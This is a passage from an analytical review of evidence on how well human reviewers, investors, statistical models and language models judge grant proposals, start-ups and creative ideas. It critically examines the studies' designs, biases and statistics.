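Li and Agha found one group of exceptions, the roughly 1% of funded grants with scores worse than 50. These would normally have had no chance, but NIH staff funded them anyway, and they did better than their scores predicted. This is some evidence that officials who overrule scores sparingly can do it well, but it doesn't show whether officials who overrule them often can too.

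### Bias against novelty, or a sound discount for risk?

Reviewers are right to give novel proposals lower scores if novel projects fail more often and their successes don't make up for it. Reviewers are biased only if they lower the scores by more than the projects' prospects justify. For a funder that depends on a few very large successes, a risky project may be worth more than a safe one with the same chance of producing something useful.

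The most careful field study is by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They redesigned an American medical school's grant competition, which had attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Applicants and reviewers did not know each other's identities.

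To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for features such as the topic, the applicant's record and the proposal's format, they found that the expected score was 2.67 points lower for the most novel proposal than for the least novel. An earlier version of the paper by Boudreau and colleagues reported a penalty of 4.5 percentile points of rank for each standard deviation of novelty.

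Scores rose with novelty at first and fell mainly among the most novel fifth of proposals. The penalty for novelty also depended heavily on the adjustments, which Boudreau and colleagues argue isolate the effect of novelty from other differences between proposals. That is reasonable, but without the adjustments, the difference was only 0.25 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Novel proposals as submitted therefore did not score much worse than the others.

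The researchers randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, so they could show that the same proposal scored lower when it was closer to the reviewer's own expertise, with a gap of roughly one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. They could not randomise how novel a proposal was, so random assignment does not settle whether novelty itself lowered scores. They accept that novel proposals might really have had worse prospects.

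*Evaluating Novelty* (Criscuolo and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in research and development projects at a large professional services firm. Projects of intermediate novelty received the largest share of the money they had asked for, while very novel ones received less. Panels were less favourable to novelty when their workload was heavy and more favourable when their expertise was more varied. A heavy workload doesn't make a project any less promising, so the workload effect hints at a problem with the judging. But the firm didn't assign workloads at random, and the study can't separate bias against novelty from sensible discounting of very novel projects.

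Laboratory experiments can hold the idea constant, as Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo did in *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012). In one experiment, volunteers first wrote in support of the view either that problems have a single correct solution or that they have several. They then rated an idea for a running shoe whose fabric adjusted its thickness to cool the foot. Arguing for a single solution made volunteers less tolerant of uncertainty, and they rated the shoe as less creative than the other group did. The shoe's commercial risk was the same for both groups, so the difference must have come from the raters' state of mind. This is good evidence that such a bias can exist, but it is weak evidence of how large the bias is on a real panel, because the volunteers weren't experts and had no money to award.

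*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in real grant competitions. 369 reviewers scored 97 projects, then saw scores supposedly given by others and could revise their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower scores than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Because the researchers controlled which scores the reviewers saw, the proposals' true risk can't explain this difference.

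Giving more weight to a critical colleague than to an enthusiastic one could be partly rational. The critic may have more useful information, because one fatal flaw can sink a project, while one extra strength rarely saves it. The experiment shows one way that discussion could make funders more cautious. Novel proposals may suffer most because they give critics more to question, but the experiment didn't test this, since it varied the scores that reviewers saw and not the novelty of the projects.

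A direct test of whether reviewers penalise novelty too heavily would compare the outcomes of novel and conventional projects with the same score. If the penalty is too heavy, the novel projects should do better on average, because they had to be unusually good to win; if it is right, the two groups should do equally well. Boudreau and colleagues can't apply this test because they deliberately designed their study not to need outcomes. Li and Agha's data offer indirect evidence against a severe bias, since better scores predicted the most-cited papers even more strongly than they predicted ordinary citations. But a highly cited paper need not be novel, and the boldest proposals may be missing from the data.

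### Bias for and against particular people

In 1997 Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold published a study of applicants for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. Sweden's public records laws gave them access to the reviewers' scores, which funders usually keep secret. They compared the competence scores with each applicant's publications and found that a woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same score. Applicants with a connection to a committee member also got a substantial bonus. The study became one of the most cited in its field. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* recently used the same competition to test AI scoring.

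Later evidence supports the finding about connections better than the one about women. In *Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (2008), Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis with newer Swedish medical applications. Women scored about 10% higher than men with comparable records, and applicants with a tie to a reviewer scored about 15% higher than those without one. The original result about women may well have been true of one small competition in the 1990s, but it is not a good estimate of how reviewers treat women in general.

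Studies of this kind rely on publication counts, which may miss real differences between applicants. An experiment avoids this by changing only the name. The 412 scientists in the study by Forscher and colleagues were taking part in such an experiment. The researchers had replaced the real applicants' names with invented ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. In a companion paper, *Little Race or Gender Bias in an Experiment of Initial Review of NIH R01 Grant Proposals* (2019), they reported little or no difference in scores.

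That result covers only the first stage of review, and only proposals that were good enough to win funding eventually. It also doesn't capture disadvantages that arise before an application reaches a reviewer. In 2011 Donna Ginther and colleagues found that Black applicants were 10 percentage points less likely than white applicants to win NIH funding, after adjusting for training, publications and previous awards. Reviewers might treat identical proposals the same way and still pass on earlier inequalities in mentoring, equipment or choice of topic.

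Reviewers' decisions also seem to depend on what they are asked to judge. Canada's national health research funder split its main grants into two programmes, one focused on the proposed science and the other on the applicant. Witteman and colleagues compared them in *Are Gender Gaps Due to Evaluations of the Applicant or the Science?* (2019), using almost 24,000 applications. After adjustment for age and field, women's success rate was 0.9 percentage points lower than men's when reviewers focused on the science, and 4 points lower when they focused on the applicant. This creates an awkward choice for funders, because reviewers judge the applicant's record most consistently.

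### Remedies that need no AI

The most reliable way to reduce noise is to average more reviews. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of n independent reviewers has a reliability of:

n × r / (1 + (n - 1) × r)

When the correlation between reviewers (r) is 0.2, the reliability of their average score is 0.43 with three reviewers and 0.75 with twelve. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that the four Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per proposal to reach 0.75, compared with the three to five they use now. Few funders could find that many. Getting extra reviews only for proposals near the funding line, where they could change the decision, would take fewer reviewers. Adding reviewers would not remove a bias that they all share, such as a distaste for very novel work.

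Attempts to improve reviewers' judgement have been disappointing. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021) reports a randomised trial with 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam. Some received detailed reports comparing their scoring with that of the whole committee, while others received only general information. The gap between reviewers' scores was no smaller in the group with detailed reports, and agreement stayed low in both groups. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a wider review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, with no clear evidence that any method worked.

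Discussion makes reviewers on a panel agree, but not necessarily on the right answer. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) presented results from mock panels that discussed some of the same applications. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within each panel, but agreement between different panels was -0.05, slightly worse than chance. Pina and colleagues cite earlier studies in which panels also reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable.

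This is a good reason to collect independent scores before a meeting and keep them on record. A funder can then see how much the reviewers disagreed before discussion, and whether discussion moved scores mostly downwards, as one would expect from the experiment by Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues. Whether funders should abolish meetings is less clear. Discussion can reveal a flaw that only one reviewer noticed, and agreement between panels doesn't measure whether the flaw was real.

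Partial lotteries are a more radical remedy. In *Research Funding: The Case for a Modified Lottery* (2016), Fang and Casadevall propose that reviewers first decide which applications deserve support, and that funders then draw the winners at random from those. This would spare reviewers fine distinctions they can't make reliably. It would also stop panels from systematically rejecting unusual proposals that had passed the first stage, and keep personal connections out of the final choice.

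A lottery discards whatever information the scores contain. Suppose the NIH could fund only half of the proposals scoring 20 or better. The better-scored half would average about 5 points better than a random half. At 9.6 citations per point, choosing by lottery would mean nearly 50 fewer citations per grant, although the true figure is probably lower for the reasons given above. Since scores are most informative at the very top, a funder could lose less by funding the few outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the rest.

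Since the mid-2010s, New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery to allocate its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional research. *The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding* (Liu et al., 2020) surveyed applicants and received 126 replies. Of the respondents, 63% favoured a lottery for Explorer Grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% favoured one for other kinds of grant. Support was higher among respondents who had won funding. Most said that the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their proposals.

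## Intuition compared with statistical models

Grant reviewers work mainly from documents, while angel investors, who put their own money into very young companies, usually meet the founder too. Many angels say they decide by gut feel. The companies they back often have no finished product or existing market, so if intuition is especially useful where uncertainty is highest, it should help angels.

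### What gut feel predicts

Huang and Pearce (2015), in *Managing the Unknowable*, began by observing five angel groups for two years and interviewing 28 experienced investors at length. The angels studied figures such as market size and expected growth, and formed an impression of the founder. By "gut feel" they meant the feeling about the deal that came from combining the two, rather than a snap judgement. When the figures and their impression of the founder conflicted, they mostly relied on the impression. They expected to lose money on most investments and were looking for a rare "homerun", which many defined as a return of at least ten times the investment.

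An experiment tested whether angels decide this way. Each of 135 angels read one of four versions of a business plan, in which the business looked strong or weak and quotations made the founder look good or bad. In one flattering quotation, the founder was three months behind on house payments but decided to carry on. Willingness to invest, on a five-point scale, averaged 2.82 for a good founder with a weak business and 2.60 for a bad founder with a strong business. The average investments were $8,100 and $7,100, respectively. Huang and Pearce report that both differences are statistically significant, but based on their published averages and spreads, only the difference in dollars is clearly larger than chance would explain. The angels' preference for a good founder over a strong business was therefore weaker than the interviews suggested.

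In the third study, another 90 angels watched recordings of 90 pitches from three technology competitions. Three angels rated each founder and business without knowing who had won. Four years after the competitions, six of the companies were homeruns, meaning they had gone public, found a buyer or returned more than ten times the investment. High ratings of the founder predicted homeruns but not survival or growth. Ratings of the business predicted none of these outcomes.

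This design largely avoids selective labels, because Huang and Pearce followed the 60 companies that lost the competitions as well as the 30 that won. But the organisers had already screened entrants on their business plans and accounts, which may be why ratings of the business predicted so little. There were also only six homeruns, and any successful sale of the company counted as one, which a charming founder may be better at arranging.

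The published figures are also inconsistent. Founder ratings averaged 4.37, with a standard deviation of 0.79, on what the paper describes as a five-point scale, and their correlation with homeruns was 0.44. For that correlation, the six homerun founders would need an average rating of about 5.7, which is above the scale's maximum. A misstated scale would explain this, and the researchers used a seven-point scale in pretests for their experiment, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely heavily on the result.

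It is also unclear whether gut feel improved anyone's decisions. The angels who judged the original competitions tended to choose founders whom the later raters liked (a correlation of 0.40), so impressions of founders help explain their choices. But winning a competition had almost no correlation with becoming a homerun (0.01), which implies that about two of the six homeruns had won, as many as expected by chance.

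Pearce and Huang argue in LSE Business Review's *Gut feeling plays an important role in early-stage investors' decisions* (2016) that angel investors can trust their intuition partly because they don't have to justify their decisions to anyone. Public funders must justify theirs, so they could not easily do the same even if the finding were solid.

### Creators and managers

Experience can mean having made new things or having chosen among them. Berg (2016) compared these two kinds of experience in the circus industry, where 339 professionals forecast how much audiences would like new acts. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports that the professionals came from 43 countries and watched the acts on video, as did 150 people from outside the circus. *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't* (Roberto, 2016) reports that more than 13,000 audience members then showed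 how popular the acts actually were.

Creators overestimated their own acts but judged other people's more accurately than managers did. CU Management, a trade magazine, attributes much of this advantage to creators' ability to see value in the more novel acts. Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn't your boss—it's your co-workers* reports that managers did no better than the outsiders.

Selective labels are not a problem here, because audiences could judge an act without a manager first approving it. However, the setting is much simpler than most innovation funding. Judging whether a new battery will work takes technical knowledge that an audience doesn't need to enjoy a circus act. Berg's suggestion that expertise tends to reduce forecasting accuracy, or at best leave it unchanged, may therefore not apply to research proposals.

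The practical advice is more likely to carry over. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016), Berg advised organisations against completely separating the people who create ideas from those who choose among them. Academic peer review follows this advice, since most reviewers are researchers, but companies where only senior managers choose among employees' ideas do not.

### Algorithms against investors

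Several researchers have compared investors with gradient-boosted trees, which are statistical models made of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts ventures using a series of questions, such as whether the founder has managed a company before, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The models below use listed features and came before LLMs that can read a whole proposal, so the comparisons are evidence about human judgement and older methods.

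Blohm, Antretter and colleagues (2020), in *It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!*, compared such a model with 255 angels who had each made at least three investments through a large European platform. The model used founders' careers and education, the company's starting capital, its tweets in its first year, and how often people were searching Google for its industry. Blohm and colleagues also estimated three biases from each angel's portfolio:

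- Local bias was the share of investments in the angel's own country.
- Overconfidence was how far the angel's largest stake exceeded their usual one.
- Loss aversion was a preference for ventures at later, safer stages.

They divided the angels at the median on each bias and on experience, measured by the number of investments made through the platform.

| Group | Average yearly return |
|---|---|
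| All angels | 2.56% |
| Algorithm | 7.26% |
| Less experienced angels | 0.31% |
| More experienced angels | 5.20% |
| Experienced, low local bias | 6.80% |
| Experienced, low overconfidence | 13.77% |
| Experienced, low loss aversion | 14.41% |
| Experienced, low on all three | 22.75% |

The algorithm outperformed the average angel investor. Only experienced angels with low overconfidence or low loss aversion clearly outperformed the algorithm. Experienced angels with low local bias alone performed about as well as it did.

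The algorithm's advantage is less impressive than it looks. The angels had backed only 51 of the 623 ventures that pitched to them, and returns existed only for those 51. The model learned to predict survival from the other 572, then chose portfolios from the 51. It was therefore picking among ventures that people had already selected, and nobody knows how it would have done with all 623. When it predicted which of two ventures would survive longer, it was right 60% of the time, not far above chance.

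The model was also trained on outcomes that the angels couldn't have known when they invested. Its training data showed which of the 572 ventures were still operating in June 2018, but the angels had been investing since late 2013. A fair test would have required training the model separately for each year, using only what had happened by then. Many of the returns were also the platform's own valuations, not money that investors had received.

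The statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. Blohm and colleagues ran them on up to 32,500 simulated portfolios, all drawn from the same 51 ventures. More simulations would make almost any difference statistically significant without adding any information about investing.

The three "biases" could equally be investment styles. If young foreign start-ups happened to do well in those years, the angels who held them would look both unbiased and successful. The best portfolio in each of the four experienced, low-bias groups returned 67.06%, so a single angel probably raised all four averages. The study shows that some experienced angels did better than the algorithm, but it doesn't show that suppressing their biases was the reason.

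In their published reply, *Algorithms and venture investment decisions*, Levy and Liguori (2021) challenge the assumption that the algorithm is an unbiased benchmark. They argue that people and algorithms both have biases, often with systemic causes. Starting capital was the model's second most important feature, and founders from wealthy families can usually raise more of it, so the model may favour them even if it predicts survival correctly.

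Retterath's *Human Versus Computer* gave venture capital professionals and a model the same information. In an online survey, 111 professionals read one-page profiles of ten companies and chose the five most promising. A boosted-tree model, developed with data on 77,279 European companies, outperformed the median professional by 25% and the average one by 29%. The survey had a respectable number of professionals but very few companies. If the model got five picks right and the median professional got four, the model would lead by 25%, so the difference could be a single company. The professionals also couldn't meet the founders, which is when investors say their intuition is most useful.

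### What investors get wrong

Diag Davenport, then a researcher at Princeton, studied 16,054 start-ups that had been through leading incubators and accelerators, programmes that support young companies. Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022) reports that up to half of venture capitalists' investments in these start-ups were "predictably bad". Investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds, such as where they had studied and how many board seats they held, especially when the start-up was weak. If investors had put the money they spent on the bad deals into shares or bonds instead, they would have earned about $900 million more on $9 billion of investments.

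This test mostly avoids selective labels, because it concerns which investments to drop, and their outcomes are known. Hindsight is also less of a problem than in the angel study. LeCompte explains in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?* that Davenport trained the model on start-ups from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on those from 2014 to 2016. But the gain depends partly on how well the stock market happened to do. A later funding round could also count as success, according to CXO Advisory, so the model was partly predicting other investors' tastes.

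To find out what investors missed, researchers need the outcomes of companies that nobody backed. *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) uses French tax records, which show the revenue of new companies whether or not they have investors. The data cover 121,936 firms. Lyonnet and Stern trained a model on firms founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, using more than 100 facts about each founder and firm. They then used it to predict the five-year revenue of 37,353 firms founded in 2010.

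Venture capitalists had backed about 120 of the 2010 firms, so Lyonnet and Stern compared them with the model's top 120. The backed firms had more revenue than the average new firm, which suggests that investors can spot promising firms, help them grow, or both. The model's choices did even better, with fewer failures and more top performers.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of an investor's return, however. A building-supplies firm may have high sales after five years but little room to grow, while a valuable drug company may have no sales at all. Lyonnet and Stern trained a model to predict exits (a sale of the company or a stock market listing), and it identified only as many as the investors had. That comparison favours the investors, because they help to arrange exits, but the clear advantage of modelling was in predicting revenue, which investors care about less than exits.

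Lyonnet and Stern also estimated returns by combining revenue with typical company valuations. Dropping the half of venture-backed firms with the lowest predicted performance would have raised the average return by 40%. Choosing only from the top 1% of all new firms would have raised it by nearly 200%, but many of those firms may not have wanted venture capital or suited it. Replacing the backed firms with those predicted to perform best in the same industries and places would have raised returns by 50%. This estimate is more realistic but still rough.

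To limit hindsight, the researchers chose only features that an investor could easily have learned at a first look, and left out others, such as bank loans. The five-year revenue of firms founded in 2006 was not known until 2011, but the model still predicted well when they dropped one of the earlier groups from its training data. The software they used to build the model was not released until 2014, so no investor could have used it in 2010. The results show that the information contained useful patterns, but not that investors ignored an available tool.

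The founders whom investors backed differed from those the model preferred:

| Founders | All new firms | Backed firms | Model's top 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 9% | 14% |
| Graduates of elite schools | 6% | 27% | 11% |
| Based in Paris | 8% | 21% | 7% |

Lyonnet and Stern then measured how much each characteristic affected funding beyond what it added to the predicted chance of an exit. By this measure, men were 1.4 times as likely to get funding as the predictions justified, founders in Paris about twice as likely, and graduates of elite schools about three times as likely. These characteristics are associated with success, but investors overestimate how strongly.

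This doesn't directly contradict Huang and Pearce, because a founder's degree is different from the impression they make in a pitch, and a trait can predict success even if investors give it too much weight. Investors may also have noticed strengths in the Paris graduates that aren't in the data, but any such strengths should have shown up in the firms' results, and the firms investors backed still had less revenue than the model's choices.

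### Screening ideas by their wording

Companies that invite the public or their employees to submit ideas can receive thousands. *Smarter Idea Selection* (Bell, Pescher and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of automatic screening on 4,191 ideas from 21 contests. The most useful signal was "word atypicality", which measures how far an idea's vocabulary departs from the words common in that contest.

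A simplified version of the measure would count the main words in an entry that few other entries use. In a contest on reducing packaging waste, "Customers refill plastic bottles in shops" would score low, because many entries would mention customers, bottles and plastic. "Awaken the planet's inner harmony" would score high, and the company could safely reject it. But "Grow fungus to cushion fragile goods" might also score high, even though it is specific, relevant and possibly the best idea in the contest.

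The best model removed 44% of the ideas while losing 14% of the good ones. In a contest with 3,000 ideas, 100 of them good, it would remove 1,320 and lose 14 good ones, whereas removing the same number at random would lose 44. Managers typically accept losing up to 30% of the good ideas if that halves the number to review, so this would be a useful reduction. A more cautious version removed 21% of the ideas without losing any winners, though a threshold that lost none in past contests could still lose one in the next.

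"Good" here means that the contest's own experts had shortlisted the idea, so the test measures agreement with those experts, not success in the market. If the experts disliked unusual ideas, the model would score better by rejecting them. Boudreau and colleagues used a related signal, unusual combinations of keywords, to measure the novelty of research proposals, so screening out unusual wording may also screen out some novelty. Bell and colleagues recognise this danger and advise companies to reject fewer ideas in emerging fields, because some fringe ideas are "seeds of new categories".

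### Models trained on past winners

The objection that a model trained on past successes will miss new kinds of success applies to some models more than others, depending partly on what the model is trained to predict. Lyonnet and Stern avoided training their main model on exits because exits partly reflect which companies investors backed in the past, and the model would have favoured similar companies.

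Blohm and colleagues trained their model on survival, which favours steady businesses. They suggest that looking for ventures very likely to survive may bring higher returns than looking for rare, very large successes. But their data cover less than five years, so few such successes had time to emerge. In Huang and Pearce's data, the founder ratings that predicted very large successes did not predict survival.

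The most direct evidence for the objection is a 2023 study by Bonelli, which Lyonnet and Stern cite. It found that venture firms using data-driven methods were better at avoiding start-ups that fail but less likely to pick major successes. Firms that prefer safer deals may also be more likely to adopt these methods, so the methods may not be the cause.

Whether this trade is worth making depends on how many total failures the fund avoids for each big success it misses. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 ventures and doubles its money overall, and six big successes produce half of the $200 million it gets back. Each big success then returns about $16.7 million. Avoiding a total failure frees $1 million, which would return $2 million elsewhere at the fund's average rate. Missing a big success also frees $1 million to return $2 million elsewhere, but the fund loses the $16.7 million,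 a net loss of $14.7 million. The fund would therefore have to avoid about seven total failures to make up for each big success it missed.

Lyonnet and Stern's results are evidence against the objection. Their model chose more firms with very high revenue than the investors did, and patterns from earlier years still held for firms founded in 2010. But they considered only industries that had already attracted venture capital, and high revenue is a familiar kind of success. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the model would treat the first company of a new kind.

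Retterath recommends letting algorithms narrow the field so that investors can concentrate on the most promising companies. This would save a lot of work, but missed unusual ventures are hardest to notice at this stage because no person would ever see them. A firm could check for this by having people review a random sample of the ventures the model rejects, backing a few of them, and tracking the rest.

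## Whether language models agree with expert reviewers

Unlike the models in the investor studies, an LLM can score a whole proposal without training on past outcomes. Researchers often check its scores against those of expert reviewers, which is much quicker than waiting for the projects' results.

### Real grant applications

*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* reports a test of six LLMs on 2,267 applications from 2023 to two British funders, the EPSRC and its counterpart for the social sciences. Because the applications were confidential, the researchers had to work offline with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they chose small and medium-sized ones that don't need specialist equipment. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, performed best. All six were far weaker than the leading models of 2026. They also read only the sections on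 the project's vision and approach, while the human reviewers could judge the team and the budget too.

Reviewers gave each application a score from 1 to 6. Members of the funding panel then scored the shortlisted ones out of 10.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer with another | 0.24 |
| Gemma with one reviewer | 0.19 |
| Gemma with the reviewers' average | 0.26 |
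| One panellist with another | 0.38 |
| Gemma with one panellist | 0.14 |
| Gemma with the panellists' average | 0.17 |

Gemma agreed with a reviewer almost as well as another reviewer did, but it agreed much less with panellists than they did with one another. The gap for panellists is partly artificial because they had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so their agreement of 0.38 with one another wasn't independent.

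Gemma's 0.26 with the reviewers' average looks better than the 0.24 between reviewers, but the comparison is unfair, because averaging removes some of the reviewers' noise. If reviewers correlate r with one another, and a judge correlates m with each of them, the judge's correlation with the average of n reviewers is:

m × √n / √(1 + (n - 1) × r)

With the unrounded figures (m = 0.186 and r = 0.242) and three reviewers, this gives 0.26, as the researchers found. A fourth human reviewer would reach 0.34.

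By the same figures, adding Gemma to a panel of two reviewers could improve the panel's agreement with a further reviewer about half as much as adding a third human would. The average of two reviewers' scores should correlate about 0.307 with a further reviewer's score. Adding Gemma raises this to 0.326, and adding a third human raises it to 0.344. A funder would first have to rescale Gemma's scores, because their standard deviation was only about 0.3 points, compared with about 0.8 for the reviewers' scores. Without rescaling, Gemma's scores would hardly affect the ranking in a simple average.

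Gemma offers modest help with a single decision. When it chose between two applications, it picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time.

Each of these Gemma scores is an average of ten. An LLM's answers are partly random, so it may give the same proposal a 4 one time and a 5 the next, and averaging removes some of that randomness. Averaging also allows finer distinctions, which are useful because LLMs tend to give nearly every proposal the same high mark. A proposal that gets four 4s and one 5 averages 4.2, ahead of one that gets five 4s. The researchers also varied the wording of the request to get a wider range of scores. Additional scores soon add little. Gemma's correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.24 with five scores and 0.26 with ten.

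*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* found a wider gap in 142 Swedish fellowship applications from the 1994 competition that Wennerås and Wold studied. The LLMs' rankings had an average correlation of 0.22 with the experts' scores, and Gemma again did best, at 0.33. For the 26 applications that two panels scored, the panels' scores had a correlation of 0.62, but this sample is small, and a panel's score should be steadier than one reviewer's.

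Gemma reached 0.33 after reading only the titles and summaries and 0.24 with the full text, a difference that chance could explain. It couldn't have checked the methods in detail from titles and summaries, so it probably reached 0.33 by recognising topics and approaches that reviewers tend to like. That might be good enough for a first sort, but an applicant wouldn't consider it a review.

### Research ideas and stronger models

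*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on 72 ideas for AI research. Three experts scored the ideas on six dimensions, including importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced them. Averaged over the six dimensions, the experts' scores correlated 0.57 with one another and 0.59 with GPT-6 Astra's.

The difference of 0.02 is well within sampling error, since a correlation of 0.59 from 72 ideas has a 95% interval of about 0.41 to 0.72. It is also unclear whether the model matched an expert, because Liu and colleagues describe the 0.59 only as a correlation with "the human scores". If these were individual experts' scores, the model did as well as another expert would. If they were the average of all three experts' scores, another expert would have reached about 0.67, so the model fell somewhat short.

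GPT-6 Astra also wrote all 72 ideas, as part of six different idea-generation systems. A general preference for its own style would raise every score equally without changing the ranking, but the test doesn't measure how well the model would judge ideas written by people. The researchers didn't put the ideas into a common format, so people and models may have agreed partly because they reacted to the same differences in length and layout.

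The exception was soundness, which is whether the core argument holds. The experts agreed with one another least about it, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them even less. Another experiment may explain why. The team had AI write out some of the ideas in more detail without changing the core proposal. For one set of ideas, the average soundness score from two LLM judges rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while scores for contribution barely changed and scores for importance fell slightly. The LLMs were therefore partly rewarding detail. This is a serious weakness for a funder, because one of the main reasons to consult a specialist is to find flaws in a well-presented argument.

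The two sets of results come from different material as well as different models, so they can't show whether newer models have closed the gap with experts. Gemma's correlation with one British reviewer was 77% of the reviewers' correlation with one another. In the InsightPro test, Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model of the same size, reached 0.43, which is 75% of the experts' 0.57. The similarity between these percentages may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the figures for the British grants were low mainly because the reviewers agreed so little, and that a stronger model might close much of the remaining gap.

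Two other studies of AI-written research ideas compared LLMs with an average of human scores. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored the quality of 50 proposals. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), three people rated ideas for quality and for what the paper calls local and global novelty. The table's last column uses the formula above to estimate how closely one more person would have matched the same average.

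| Study and criterion | People with one another | LLM with the average | One more person with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoring Grant Applications*, overall score | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| *IdeaScientist*, quality | 0.56 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.63 |
| *Tracing the Influence*, quality | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| *Tracing the Influence*, local novelty | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| *Tracing the Influence*, global novelty | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

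The LLMs did slightly worse on quality than an extra person in one study and much worse in the other. The LLM did better on novelty than an extra person would have.

Other researchers have found the opposite for novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports 50 comparisons of research questions by how non-obvious they were. Experts agreed with one another 60% of the time and LLMs with one another 52% of the time, but experts and LLMs agreed in as few as 22% of cases. Chance agreement would be 50% if there were no ties. The experts said that many AI-written questions copied the form of a research gap without being very original, so the LLMs may have favoured them for their phrasing. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also reports that LLMs' judgements of novelty corresponded poorly to scientists', partly because the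 LLMs rated almost everything as middling.

Some of this conflict may be due to the exact question asked. A model can partly establish whether an idea is new by comparing it with earlier papers, which Liu and colleagues supplied to their LLM judges for some of the scores. Whether an idea is obvious depends on what would have occurred to people in the field, which is harder to find in print.

### Business models and creative work

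In 2025, Anil Doshi and colleagues compared how LLMs and human experts ranked business models, 60 written by AI and 60 from a competition. Single evaluations by LLMs were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings pooled across several LLMs, prompts and assigned roles tended to resemble the experts' rankings.

Pooling repeated answers from one model is less useful, because it can't remove a preference that the model shows every time. Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, had ChatGPT 5.2 score 30 short exercises by creative professionals, 20 times each. The rank correlation between its average scores and those of four human judges was 0.89 for drawings, 0.54 for mathematical puzzles and 0.55 for very short stories. Each figure comes from only ten works, so the two lower ones are very uncertain. The judges agreed with each other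 most about the drawings and least about the stories.

ChatGPT's 20 sets of scores were almost identical, but they didn't match the judges' scores. The judges gave one story an average of 7 out of 10, while ChatGPT gave it a 4 all 20 times. If a funder had rerun the model to check that score, getting another 4 would have given it false reassurance.

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such differences. They took 26 standards that people use to judge creativity and asked six LLMs how important each one was. On average, the LLMs treated 17 as important. They gave the most weight to novelty and little to an idea's social and commercial context, such as whether it was fashionable or came from a prestigious brand.

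The team then had the LLMs and three trained judges rate 1,103 ideas that volunteers had written. The individual LLMs' ratings correlated with the judges' average at between 0.41 and 0.52. The two LLMs that had endorsed the most standards agreed most with the judges, and the two that had endorsed the fewest agreed least, but with only six models this pattern is suggestive at best. Pooling all six models' ratings gave a correlation of 0.50, no better than the best model alone.

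In a final experiment that tested the effect of context directly, 1,195 people each rated the creativity of one of 15 Kickstarter products, and the LLMs rated them all. Some descriptions included an extra sentence about the product's context. A sentence about a prestigious brand raised people's ratings by 0.29 points, and one about fashion raised them by 0.33, while the LLMs' ratings rose by only 0.01 in each case. A brand doesn't make a product more original, so ignoring it was arguably right if the aim was to judge the idea. An investor who wanted to predict sales might have good reason to prefer the people's ratings.

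### Planting flaws in proposals

In a perturbation test, researchers deliberately introduce a flaw into a proposal and check whether a reviewer notices it. Because they know what the flaw is, they don't need to treat experts' scores as correct.

Thorne and colleagues devised 42 flaws of six kinds, inserted them into their six EPSRC proposals, and generated more than 7,000 reviews of the altered versions. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, as the reviewer in three arrangements. In the simplest, it read the whole proposal at once. In another, it reviewed groups of related sections separately. In the most elaborate, it played five characters, such as a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, who ranked one another's reviews before a "chair" combined them. Three other LLMs then decided by majority whether each review had criticised the flaw or an obvious consequence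 of it.

The table counts only clear detections.

| Kind of flaw | Example | All arrangements | Section by section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the call | The call has different aims | 41% | 53% |
| Funding | An inflated budget | 29% | 36% |
| Timeline | A schedule longer than the call allows | 21% | 27% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners | 14% | 30% |
| Competency | Key staff missing | 8% | 11% |
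| Clarity | Vague methods or unexplained acronyms | 6% | 15% |

The model missed nearly four in five of the flaws. Its best result, on fit with the call, may overstate its ability. Thorne and colleagues planted those flaws in the funder's call documents, not in the proposals, and they suspect that the model was trained on many similar documents and detected the unusual wording.

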